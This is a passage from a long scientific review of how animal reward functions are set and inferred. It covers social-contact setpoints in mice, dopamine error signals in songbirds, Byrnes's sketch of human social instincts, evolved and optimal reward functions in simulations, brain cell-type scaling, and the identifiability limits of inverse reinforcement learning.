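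Yoshida and colleagues take these results to suggest that homeostatic theory extends to social contact. The evidence for a social setpoint is stronger than for most proposed setpoints because the activity of some neurons tracks the need for contact. A setpoint also explains why interaction increases with time alone and then declines. But the drive formula also predicts that too much company is punishing, and that a minute of contact is more rewarding after five days alone than after one. These experiments do not settle either prediction.

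It is also unclear whether the fall in drive is itself the reward. Most reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so mice might like stimulation of the reunion neurons because it relieves loneliness. They might instead like it because it sends the VTA a separate signal that company has arrived. For hunger and thirst, the evidence favoured a separate signal. In either case, a setpoint for contact doesn't explain why people care what a companion thinks of them.

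### Dopamine and mistakes in song

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises until his own song resembles it, without getting food as a reward. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, made adult males hear false errors in their own songs. A speaker played 50 milliseconds of song-like sound over a certain syllable about half the times a bird sang it.

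The group recorded 125 neurons in the VTA, and 17 of them responded to these errors. Their firing dropped by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% when the syllable was undistorted, at the moment when the distortion would have come. The group confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons projected to Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song, and 13 of those 14 signalled errors.

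The neurons didn't distinguish distorted from normal song when a silent bird heard recordings of both, so the distortion isn't bad in the way a bitter taste is. In some birds, the distortion was one of the bird's own syllables, played at the wrong moment. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that this kind of noise can even make a bird prefer the place where the noise is played. Fewer than 15% of the VTA's dopamine neurons project to the song system, so the same sound could count as an error for singing and as a reward for choosing a place.

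Kasdin and Duffy (2025) summarise evidence that birds use the signal to learn their song. When experimenters stimulated dopamine release in Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the bird raised the pitch of that syllable. Disrupting dopamine there impaired this kind of learning.

### What the song has to match

The birds seem to judge their song by two standards. Gadagkar and colleagues distorted one syllable about half of the time and another about 20% of the time. Firing rose by 67% when the first syllable came out undistorted, but by only 22% for the second, where a good result was less surprising. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains that the bird compares his song with a template, which is his ultimate goal, and with the quality he expects from recent practice. The match to the template acts as the reward, and the expected quality as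 the prediction.

The template is a memory of the tutor's song. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one circuit both stores this memory and detects errors. In the model, an auditory area receives the sound of the tutor's song along with timing signals from a region that later controls singing, and it learns to cancel the expected sound at each moment. When the bird itself sings, any remaining activity is the error.

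Suppose the tutor's song at one moment has a strength of 3 in a low pitch band and 1 in a high one. The circuit learns to subtract these values from the strengths in the young bird's own song. If he sings 2 and 2, the remainders are −1 and +1, and their sizes add up to a mismatch of 2. If the reward is minus the mismatch, it is −2. A bird whose recent attempts earned an average reward of −3 would then have a prediction error of +1, even though his song still doesn't match the tutor's.

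In a simulation, this kind of error signal was enough to train a simple learner to copy a real finch's song. The version of the model that learned through inhibitory neurons also best matched recordings from the auditory forebrain. But those recordings came from adults, so they don't show how young birds form the memory.

A young songbird gets only part of the standard for its song from its tutor. *Mind the gap* (Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2016) studied zebra finches raised by Bengalese finch foster parents. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but separated them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. Some neurons in their auditory cortex registered these gaps and fired selectively to zebra finch song. The genome therefore seems to specify part of the song's rhythm, while the bird learns the syllables from experience.

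The signal for song errors is hard to classify as either ground truth or learned prediction. It isn't a copy of a reward prediction, but innate circuitry sets only part of the standard it uses. The evaluation also seems to start outside the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) traced it to a cortex-like area that projects to the dopamine neurons. Neurons in this area responded to distorted sound only during singing, and damage to the area impaired song learning. This is difficult to explain for any theory in which learned circuits only predict reward and never help to define it.

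The genome could instead specify when to learn a standard and what to do with it. Byrnes suggests something similar for goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In his sketch, a crude innate detector, which can mistake a boot for a mother, trains a predictor of "mother" during those hours, and then learning stops permanently. The predictor's output goes to a fixed place in the brain, where an innate rule can reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

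### A female's call

Of these cases, a female's response to a male's song is the closest to approval. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine in Area X while males sang alone or to a female. With a female present, the rise in dopamine after an undistorted syllable was about 64% smaller. Thirsty males also ignored more of the lights that signalled water, and the lights evoked less dopamine while the males sang.

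The female's calls, by contrast, raised dopamine in Area X. The rise averaged 4.5 standard deviations when she called during the male's song and 1.9 when she called while he was silent. A neighbouring part of the striatum showed no such difference.

The male's response must depend on more than an innate detector for the sound of the call, because recorded female calls from a speaker had no reliable effect during his song. It must also depend on the timing of the female's calls, her other behavior or what the male has learned about her. Roeser and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus and related systems might set the bird's priorities, but they say the mechanism is unclear. They also cite a study in which a mate's calls became rewarding to female zebra finches during adulthood, so experience probably plays some part.

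### Byrnes's sketch of human social instincts

People can learn that others approve of them from a smile, an email or a rumour. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (preprint, revised May 2026), Byrnes proposes how an innate circuit could respond to all three.

Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. Any of them can switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A learned predictor, one of his Thought Assessors, then trains on the flag and can eventually switch it on when a person merely thinks about someone.

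The flag indicates that a thought is about another person, but not how that person feels. To represent the feeling, Byrnes reuses predictors that have trained on the thinker's own feelings. Suppose Ahmed has a predictor for his own pleasure, and he sees Zoe smile. The flag briefly cuts his attention to signals from his own body. The part of his cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits the rest of his thought, which is about Zoe. His concept of pleasure becomes active, and so does the predictor. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second, and Ahmed doesn't have to feel any pleasure himself.

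The predictor has to stop learning during that moment. It signals pleasure while Ahmed's body shows none, and the error would train it to stop responding to other people's feelings. In the sketch, the predictor learns only while Ahmed is paying attention to his own body.

An innate rule then combines the two signals. If the flag is on and the pleasure predictor is active, someone else seems pleased. Whether that is good depends on a further signal for friend or enemy, and its importance depends on how aroused Ahmed is. Byrnes draws this as a diagram without an equation, but it amounts to roughly

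reward ≈ arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

where friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. Suppose Ahmed's friendship with his boss and with his neighbour is 0.5 in both cases, but his arousal is 0.8 with the boss and 0.2 with the neighbour. If each shows a pleasure of 1, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.1. If a rival with a friendship of −0.5 shows a displeasure of −1, and arousal is 0.8, the reward is also 0.4. Byrnes uses the same rule to explain compassion and schadenfreude.

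The flag responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact with Ahmed or speaks to him, which is usually when that person is thinking about him. The pleasure he notices in other people is therefore mostly pleasure about him, so he learns to want people to be pleased with him, even though nothing in this rule detects approval. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation rewards.

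| Part of the sketch | Observed | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Innate cues | Animals have innate behaviours towards their own species, such as mating and parenting | All the cues switch on one general flag |
| Others' feelings | People cringe when they see someone else take a punch | The flag cuts attention to the body, and learning stops |
| Innate rule | Rats free trapped companions, but only if they are friendly towards them | The brain combines arousal, friendship and apparent pleasure |

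The observations in the last two rows could have much simpler explanations. Byrnes points out that a rat might help a companion because it finds a happy squeak rewarding. He guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues found their neurons. But those neurons are poor candidates, because any sign of another animal should switch on the flag, yet the mice still needed company when they could only hear and smell companions.

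Byrnes is confident about the innate cues and the learned predictors and fairly confident about the simulations, but he calls his specific social circuits "much more new and speculative". He has already changed one of them. He used to think people want approval mainly from those they admire, and now thinks this desire depends on how high the stakes feel. The friendship signal is the weakest part, because he attributes it to many circuits he doesn't specify, which could make the rule fit almost any social reaction. He makes one testable prediction, that people who are less easily aroused should care more about status relative to compassion.

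### Could approval be a learned reward?

A simpler view is that social rewards get their value from ordinary rewards, without a social rule. Babies get food, warmth and care from other people, so TD learning should give value to whatever comes before these rewards, including a smile. Approval stays useful throughout life because people help those they like, so its value need not fade. On this view, the symbol grounding problem largely disappears, because ordinary rewards can train the value of any learned concept.

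Byrnes argues that the desire for admiration is innate. His evidence is that children show it very early, often when it brings no obvious benefit, and that he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. He also thinks the desire exists in every culture but is almost absent in some psychopaths. This evidence is not decisive, because the desire could also be learned. Babies everywhere depend on other people, and admiration from important people is usually useful, so a learned desire for it might generalise to Tom Hanks.

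A better argument is that people quickly drop other habits once they stop being useful, such as wearing a winter coat after moving to the tropics. A purely learned interest in other people's happiness should disappear just as easily. But being liked rarely stops being useful, so everyday life seldom provides a clean test of this.

The two views also overlap. In Byrnes's sketch, experience affects whose feelings matter, since someone who feeds a hungry person may come to count as that person's friend. The views differ on whether another person's pleasure can be rewarding if it has never predicted any other reward.

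The animal evidence counts against the simplest version of the learned view. Going without food didn't activate the isolation neurons in mice. Isolated mice entered the cloth tunnel more often but didn't spend a larger share of their time there, which suggests they wanted its touch more than its warmth. In Harry Harlow's experiments, infant monkeys clung to a soft cloth "mother" even when only a wire one gave milk. These results suggest that touch is a primary reward, but people could still learn to value approval because it leads to touch.

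Songbirds would allow a more direct test. Experimenters could raise male finches without adult females, then measure dopamine when a female first calls in response to their first courtship song. A strong dopamine response to that call would suggest that the reward is innate, while one that grew over many courtships would suggest that it is learned.

Experimenters could test Byrnes's rule by raising rats in pairs and feeding one at times unrelated to the other's food, warmth or contact. The fed rat's pleasure would then predict nothing for its partner. If the partner still worked to get it fed, that would be hard to explain as learning by association. Making one rat's meals predict hunger for the other would be a worse test, because the fed rat might then count as an enemy under Byrnes's rule, and both views would predict that its pleasure is unwelcome to its partner. The experimenters would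 also need to play recordings of happy squeaks. If the partner worked just as hard to hear those, an innate response to the sound would be enough to explain its behavior, and it wouldn't need to represent its companion's feelings.

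## How evolution sets the reward function

If rats like the sound of happy squeaks before they have learned anything about them, the explanation must involve their ancestors. Presumably, the ancestors that liked such sounds left more offspring. Any model that includes an innate reward relies on a similar evolutionary history.

In the usual picture, an animal learns from reward during its life, while over generations mutations change the reward function and natural selection keeps the versions whose owners reproduce most. Reward can come many times an hour, but each life gives only one result for selection to act on. In Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, the computer scientist David Ackley says he chose death as a teacher because he was looking for the least informative one possible.

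Selection depends directly on reproduction, but no sense organ can measure an animal's reproductive success. According to *Learning and evolution*, the senses provide a huge amount of information throughout life, but it shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Evolution may be able to turn this information into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself.

In a reply to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says it is basically correct that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function. He contrasts this view with that of Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby's school, who think learning within a lifetime matters less. If they are right, selection shapes much of behaviour directly, and the reward function explains less of it.

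### Creatures that inherit an evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a world with both levels. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls to bump into and trees to hide in. Each creature had two simple neural networks that received the same input. The action network chose where to move, starting from inherited weights that changed with experience. The evaluation network rated the creature's present situation, and its inherited weights never changed. The reward for a move was the change in this rating:

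r = E(now) − E(before)

The creature became more likely to repeat the move in that situation if the rating rose, and less likely if it fell.

Suppose a creature's evaluation network copies the signal for a plant to the north. In a recent reconstruction of this world, that signal is 0.83 when the plant is two squares away and 1 when it is next to the creature. A step north therefore gives a reward of +0.17, and the creature learns to approach plants. If a mutation reverses the sign, the same step gives −0.17, and the creature learns to avoid plants and starves. The programmer doesn't have to specify that plants are good, because creatures with the opposite rule die out.

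The formula is a TD error with no separate reward term and no discounting, so Singh and colleagues describe Ackley and Littman as having evolved secondary reward. But the creatures inherit the evaluation, E, and can't revise it, which makes the signal a primary reward. The signal also equals drive reduction if E is minus the drive. The homeostatic theory specifies in advance which bodily variables determine reward, whereas in Ackley and Littman's model selection can make E depend on any input, including the sight of a carnivore.

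Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they gave no statistical tests and did not report many of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping each run when the last creature died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested creatures that used short lists of soft if-then rules instead of neural networks.

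| | Mean survival in steps, neural networks | Mean survival in steps, rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

For comparison, populations with fixed random networks lasted 905 steps, and populations that moved at random lasted 864.

With neural networks, adding evolution to learning gained only about 6%. Learning helped even without inheritance, when selection could not improve the evaluation networks. The results are therefore better evidence that learning helps than that an evolved reward function does. Evolution alone did worse than random movement, which is odd because selection should help at least a little. The runs may have been too short, since Kelly reports that successful individuals in the original world lived for 25,000 steps, more than twelve times the limit in the reconstruction.

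Adding evolution to learning extended survival by about 128 steps in the rule-based creatures, compared with 61 in the neural ones. Rule-based creatures that only learned also outlasted neural creatures that both learned and evolved. The benefit of an inherited evaluation seems to depend on the learner that uses it.

Kelly also reports that Ackley edited the genes of evolved creatures by hand so that they would use resources the others had missed. The edited creatures did better as individuals, but their populations stayed small, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests a designer's idea of an improvement can differ from what selection would keep.

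### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto wanted a general definition of the reward function that selection should favour. Singh and colleagues write the optimal reward function as

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

with the maximum taken over every reward function r that the learner could have. To score one of these functions, they put a learner that uses it into an environment drawn at random from a given set. The history h is everything that happens in that learner's life, and F(h) is its fitness, such as the number of its offspring. E is the average over environments and lives. The search for a good reward function therefore contains a second search, in which each learner looks for good behaviour using the reward it has.

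The candidate reward functions always include the fitness-based reward, which gives the learner a point whenever its fitness rises. The best candidate therefore does at least as well as the fitness-based reward, and the interesting cases are those in which it does better.

In one experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners vary between environments. Eating removes hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

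The agent learns with a TD algorithm for 75,000 steps. Its reward can depend only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a reward function consists of four numbers. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 combinations, and this one gave the highest fitness:

| | Hungry | Not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Not thirsty | −0.01 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first column matters most. In that column, thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so it is worth roughly 0.4. A meal raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5, a gain of 0.51. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but then it didn't eat often enough.

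Relief from thirst is therefore a primary reward for this agent, although water adds nothing to its fitness directly. An agent with a fitness-based reward can also learn to value water, but only after value has spread from the food back along the route to the drink. The thirst penalty makes drinking rewarding immediately. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because that differs between environments.

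Some of the rewards reflect how the agent learns more than its need for food or water. The agent starts with all its action values close to 0. If every hungry step gives a reward of −0.05, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores. A reward function that gave 0 for everything except being fed did very badly, presumably because it didn't encourage this exploration. An agent with more optimistic starting values might not need the negative rewards. The reward of 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry may mean little, because that situation is so rare that the reward hardly affects fitness.

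A second experiment produced something like play. Food came in boxes that the agent had to open, but in one condition the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent slightly less for a half-open box than for most other situations (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty and could already open them when food appeared. A fitness-based reward gave it nothing to learn from until then. Curiosity could have become a primary reward in this way.

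### When rewarding fitness fails

The gap was largest in a third experiment, in which a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird couldn't see the new worm until it got there. Singh and colleagues report how many worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
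| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| For eating and for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating had a faulty model of its world. It expected worms where it had found them before and didn't remember which corridors it had already checked, so it got stuck. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird hadn't taken recently in the same place. With this reward function, the bird searched the corridors systematically, even though its model was still wrong.

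A better learner wouldn't need such a reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) gave another bird a memory of which corridors it had checked. That bird ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the limited bird with the best reward function, so the reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

They also tested birds that could always see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. Getting to a worm and eating it never took more than eight steps, so a bird that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible with the fitness-based reward. A bird with a shorter horizon often couldn't foresee any reward and moved at random, so a reward for actions not taken recently helped it. In some cases, this reward helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. A bird that didn't plan at all gained nothing, because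 it acted at random whatever the reward.

Animals have short lives, incomplete senses and limited foresight, so selection should give them rewards for more than reproduction. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about people's preferences. Valuing intermediate things such as food and sex helps people because they don't fully understand the causes and statistics of the world. A person who did would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible.

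The framework explains why a reward function might take a certain form, but the experimenters choose the environments, the learner, the measure of fitness and the inputs to the reward function. The search could find a penalty for thirst only because the agent already had a thirst signal. The framework also doesn't specify which cells would turn that signal into reward.

### Thousands of cell types

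If evolution wrote a detailed reward function into the brain, the brain's anatomy might show signs of it. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that recent atlases of the mouse brain do show such signs. The atlases sort neurons into thousands of types by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but most of those neurons belong to a few types. The hypothalamus, thalamus, brainstem and pallidum have the greatest variety.

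Chen and Macosko describe the relation between the number of neurons and the number of types as a power law:

number of types ∝ (number of neurons)^b

The number of types reportedly scales sublinearly with the number of neurons (b below 1) in the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. It reportedly scales superlinearly (b above 1) in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, together called the steering subsystem, after Byrnes. If the exponents were, for illustration, 0.5 and 1.2, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types under the first exponent and about 250 times as many under the second. Superlinear scaling can't continue indefinitely, because the number of neurons per type keeps shrinking.

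They think the two patterns reflect different jobs. A learning region can grow by copying the same units, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network. The cortex in the human lineage doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only about 6 million years, mainly by adding more of the same kinds of cell. Each innate behaviour or drive needs its own inputs, outputs and timing, so evolution has to add new cell types for it.

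Chen and Macosko equate the steering subsystem with the animal's reward function. A chess program's reward function can be simple, with +1 for winning and −1 for losing. An animal can fail in many more ways, so Chen and Macosko expect its reward function to include many innate pleasures and aversions. They cite rodent experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups caused thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation.

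The presence of many distinct cell types is reasonable evidence for innate circuitry, although some types may exist for no particular reason. Hamidi and Deacon point out that evolution also includes processes such as genetic drift, which can make organisms more complex without making them fitter.

The inference from innate circuitry to reward is much weaker. Chen and Macosko's main example is swallowing, in which a circuit in the lower brainstem activates dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing. An animal would need those specialised cells even if it never learned anything. The retina, which they also discuss, has dozens of cell types that process vision without computing whether what the animal sees is good. The thalamus also has diverse cell types, but Chen and Macosko don't include it in the steering subsystem.

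The number of cell types is therefore a poor guide to the number of rewards. Even cells that track a bodily need may not produce reward themselves, since hunger and thirst neurons seem mostly to set the strength of signals from elsewhere. A more useful count would include only the types whose activity teaches an animal to repeat or avoid what it has just done. That would probably exclude the neurons that time a swallow but include the isolation neurons, since mice avoid places where experimenters excite these neurons.

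Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the division into subsystems and thank him for help with the writing, so their article's interpretation of the atlases is not independent support for his model. The atlases themselves are still independent evidence about cell types.

### What an appeal to evolution leaves out

Saying that evolution set the reward function identifies a process but doesn't specify the function. Hamidi and Deacon object that this answer "only passes the explanatory burden one level deeper". They argue that evolution can't be the final explanation because it requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves.

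Hamidi and Deacon look for an explanation of agency in thermodynamics. In the model they favour, one chemical process makes catalysts and another builds a container around them. Each process would soon use up its materials if it ran alone, but together they keep each other going and can repair damage. This system can persist or fail to, so in a minimal sense it has something at stake before there are genes or brains. Hamidi and Deacon say this is necessary but not sufficient for a theory of agency, and they don't claim to have shown how it would work in a brain.

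Their answer might explain why anything can be good or bad for a living thing, but it doesn't tell a neuroscientist how much reward a thirsty mouse gets from a drop of water. Their argument that evolution often doesn't optimise is more useful for that question. Organisms need only be good enough to survive and reproduce. Many of the 3,240 reward functions in the hungry and thirsty world did better than the fitness-based one, and selection might have produced any of them. So even if researchers knew exactly what fitness meant for a species, they couldn't calculate its reward function from that alone.

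A reward function can also look badly designed because the environment has changed since it evolved. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time. Similarly, people's liking for calorie-dense food suited a world without processed sugar. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, uses simulations to study rewards that keep changing with their environment, whereas Singh and colleagues search for one reward function that suits a fixed set of environments.

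An evolutionary explanation is more informative if it predicts differences between species. If the rats' sudden attraction to a salt lever evolved because their ancestors sometimes ran short of sodium, the effect should be weaker in animals whose natural diet always contains enough sodium. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with such a species, provided its ancestors ate the same kind of diet for long enough.

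## Inferring the reward function from behaviour and recordings

Researchers can also infer a reward function that would explain an animal's behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 to model how people and animals learn, and to find reward functions that would make artificial agents behave successfully. They also argued that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what the animal does in each situation. If a mouse runs to a water spout from anywhere in a maze, a single reward for water can explain every route.

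To infer the reward, the researcher has to assume how the animal turns reward into choices, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong estimate of the reward. For example, Singh's simulated bird was rewarded both for worms and for actions it hadn't taken recently. An observer who assumed that the bird remembered which corridors it had checked would conclude that it was rewarded only for worms.

### Two reward functions for the same behaviour

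Even a correct model of how the animal chooses isn't enough to infer its reward function. For example, a mouse at a fork might have a crumb worth 0.5 on the right and a tunnel on the left that leads, one step later, to water worth 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the left route is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the mouse should go left.

We add the shaping term described earlier, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward for each move from s to s′. In the table, Φ is 2 for the tunnel and 0 everywhere else.

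| | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork to tunnel | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| Tunnel to water | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| Fork to crumb | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discounted total, left | 0.9 | 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Discounted total, right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A mouse with the new reward function likes the tunnel and dislikes the water, but it still goes left and walks through the tunnel to the spout. It doesn't stay in the tunnel because each extra step there earns a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Staying forever would give a discounted total of −2, which is worse than the −1 for leaving.

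To see why this works for any choice of Φ, add up the extra rewards along a route through places s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term except the first cancels, as long as Φ is 0 where the route ends. The remaining term depends only on the starting point, so it can't make one route better than another. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, credits Ng, Harada and Russell with the general proof in 1999. Their result limits what we can infer about reward from behaviour.

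Real mice sometimes go right, and many methods use such choices to estimate how much better one option is than another. This doesn't remove the ambiguity, because left is better by 0.4 under both reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that the ambiguity remains for two standard models of noisy choice, even with unlimited data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for situations the animal never gets into. For example, we can't infer how bad a cat would be from the behaviour of a laboratory mouse that never meets one.

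*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that researchers can narrow the answer further only by restricting the form of the reward function or fixing Φ in some other way. For example, they could assume that a place always gives the same reward, however the mouse got there. That would rule out the new function in the table, in which entering the tunnel gives 1.8 and staying there gives −0.2. But it could also exclude the true answer, because it would rule out the homeostatic theory, in which reward depends on how much the body's state has changed.

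### Rewards inferred from real mice

Several recent studies use inverse reinforcement learning on animals. In *MA-UITD* (2026), pairs of mice had to go to the same zone to earn a reward. The method allowed each mouse's inferred reward to depend only on the two animals' positions and the distance between them, because inferring rewards without prior knowledge is "severely underconstrained". The followers' inferred reward rose steeply near their partners, while the leaders' depended mainly on their own position.

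The mice earned rewards only by cooperating, so followers may have stayed close to the leader because they had learned that this led to rewards, rather than because they enjoyed company. The reward inferred by the method could therefore be a learned value.

The same problem affects rewards that change with experience. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as learning progressed. The models predicted held-out actions, so they are useful summaries of what the mice were trying to do, but primary reward shouldn't change just because a mouse has learned the labyrinth.

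Thirst makes the behaviour even harder to interpret. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) describes ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. They could get water from one spout, at most once every 90 seconds. The model uses a mouse's recent history to infer when the mouse switches from one intention to another. A mouse might leave the spout because it is less thirsty, which changes the reward, or because it has learned that the spout will be dry for a while, which changes only its prediction.

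### Subtracting the prediction from dopamine

Dopamine recordings might help to separate the two. If dopamine neurons signal the TD error, a researcher can rearrange its formula to find the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Inferring the reward from δ also requires knowing V. When a trained mouse gets water that it fully expected, δ is 0. If the mouse predicted 1 but the researcher assumes it predicted 0.6, the inferred reward is 0.6 instead of 1. If the assumed values are wrong by Φ(s), the inferred reward is wrong by Φ(s) − γΦ(s′). This error is the shaping term with its sign reversed, so even perfect recordings of δ would leave the reward uncertain unless the researcher knew V.

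Recording from the first day of learning doesn't necessarily help either. Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same errors as one without them whose initial values are higher by Φ, provided that both have the same experiences. A mouse with the new reward function in the table and initial values of 0 has an error of 1.8 on first entering the tunnel and −1 at the water. A mouse with the original reward function that initially expects 2 in the tunnel has the same errors, 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 and 1 − 2 = −1. Their dopamine would look identical, although the first mouse finds entering the tunnel rewarding and the second only overestimates the reward that follows.

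Still, predictions are easier to control than rewards. If an experimenter gives an animal something it has no reason to expect, the prediction error is close to the reward itself. The experimenter can then compare responses to food and water, or to water in thirsty and sated mice. First encounters are therefore useful for estimating reward. For instance, hungry mice's modest first response to chocolate pellets is probably a better estimate of primary reward than their larger response the next day.

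The calculation also assumes that the recorded neurons share the same prediction error, discount rate and predictions, but dopamine neurons differ in all three. If Namboodiri is right that dopamine indicates which events have causes worth learning, subtracting V won't recover the reward at all.

### Dopamine as the reward for a simulated mouse

In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) used dopamine itself as the reward, without the subtraction. They recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum while mice wandered around an empty arena in the dark. Software divided the mice's movements into 37 common "syllables", such as rearing, grooming or turning, which typically lasted about 0.4 seconds.

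Dopamine rose during nearly every syllable, by roughly as much as it did when a mouse found an unexpected chocolate chip. When it rose more than usual, the mouse used that syllable more often over the next few minutes, and its choice of syllables became less predictable for a few seconds. To test whether dopamine caused the increase in use, the researchers stimulated dopamine release 75% of the times a mouse performed a chosen target syllable. The mice used the target syllable more, and continued to do so in later sessions without stimulation, though only nine of them clearly learned.

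The group then trained a simulated agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its state was the current syllable, its action was to choose the next one, and its reward was the measured dopamine peak. The agent learned syllable transitions similar to those of the mice, and matched them best when dopamine also briefly made its choices more random.

The stimulation result is strong evidence that dopamine reinforces movements even when no reward is available. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* also interprets it as support for dopamine as a teaching signal. But a teaching signal doesn't have to be a reward. In the group's comparison, treating dopamine as a reward worked better than treating it as a prediction error. The group acknowledges, however, that this holds only for their model and that other versions with a prediction error also fit the data.

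The simulation also doesn't explain why dopamine rises more for one syllable than another. Markowitz and colleagues suggest the difference might reflect a motor plan, an action prediction error or an error about what the mouse senses as it moves. They consider random fluctuations less likely, because the behaviour changed in a characteristic way over each session. If the difference reflects an action prediction error, the simulated mouse is maximising something that isn't a reward in the brain.

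### What a correlation of 0.3 shows

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used the same recordings to test whether the reward can be inferred from behaviour alone. Its method, first released in 2025, infers a range of possible rewards for each transition between syllables instead of a single number. It looks for rewards that make the animal's total reward at least as likely as the learner's to exceed any given level. In a simulated grid with one reliable goal and one risky goal, the method used ten examples of cautious behaviour to recover both the average reward and the extra variability at the risky goal.

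For the mice, the group analysed 159 sequences made up of ten syllables. They inferred the rewards without using the dopamine traces. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, higher than for methods that infer a single number.

A correlation of 0.3 means that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 9% of the variation, which is evidence that behaviour contains some information about dopamine. A useful comparison would be how well a simple count of each transition predicts dopamine, since Markowitz and colleagues had already found that mice use high-dopamine syllables more often.

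Adding a shaping term to the inferred reward would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged but could raise or lower the correlation. The result therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent reward functions the method's assumptions favour, and Wu and colleagues accept that the method doesn't recover a unique one. The figure doesn't show that the method found 30% of the mouse's reward function, or that dopamine is the reward.

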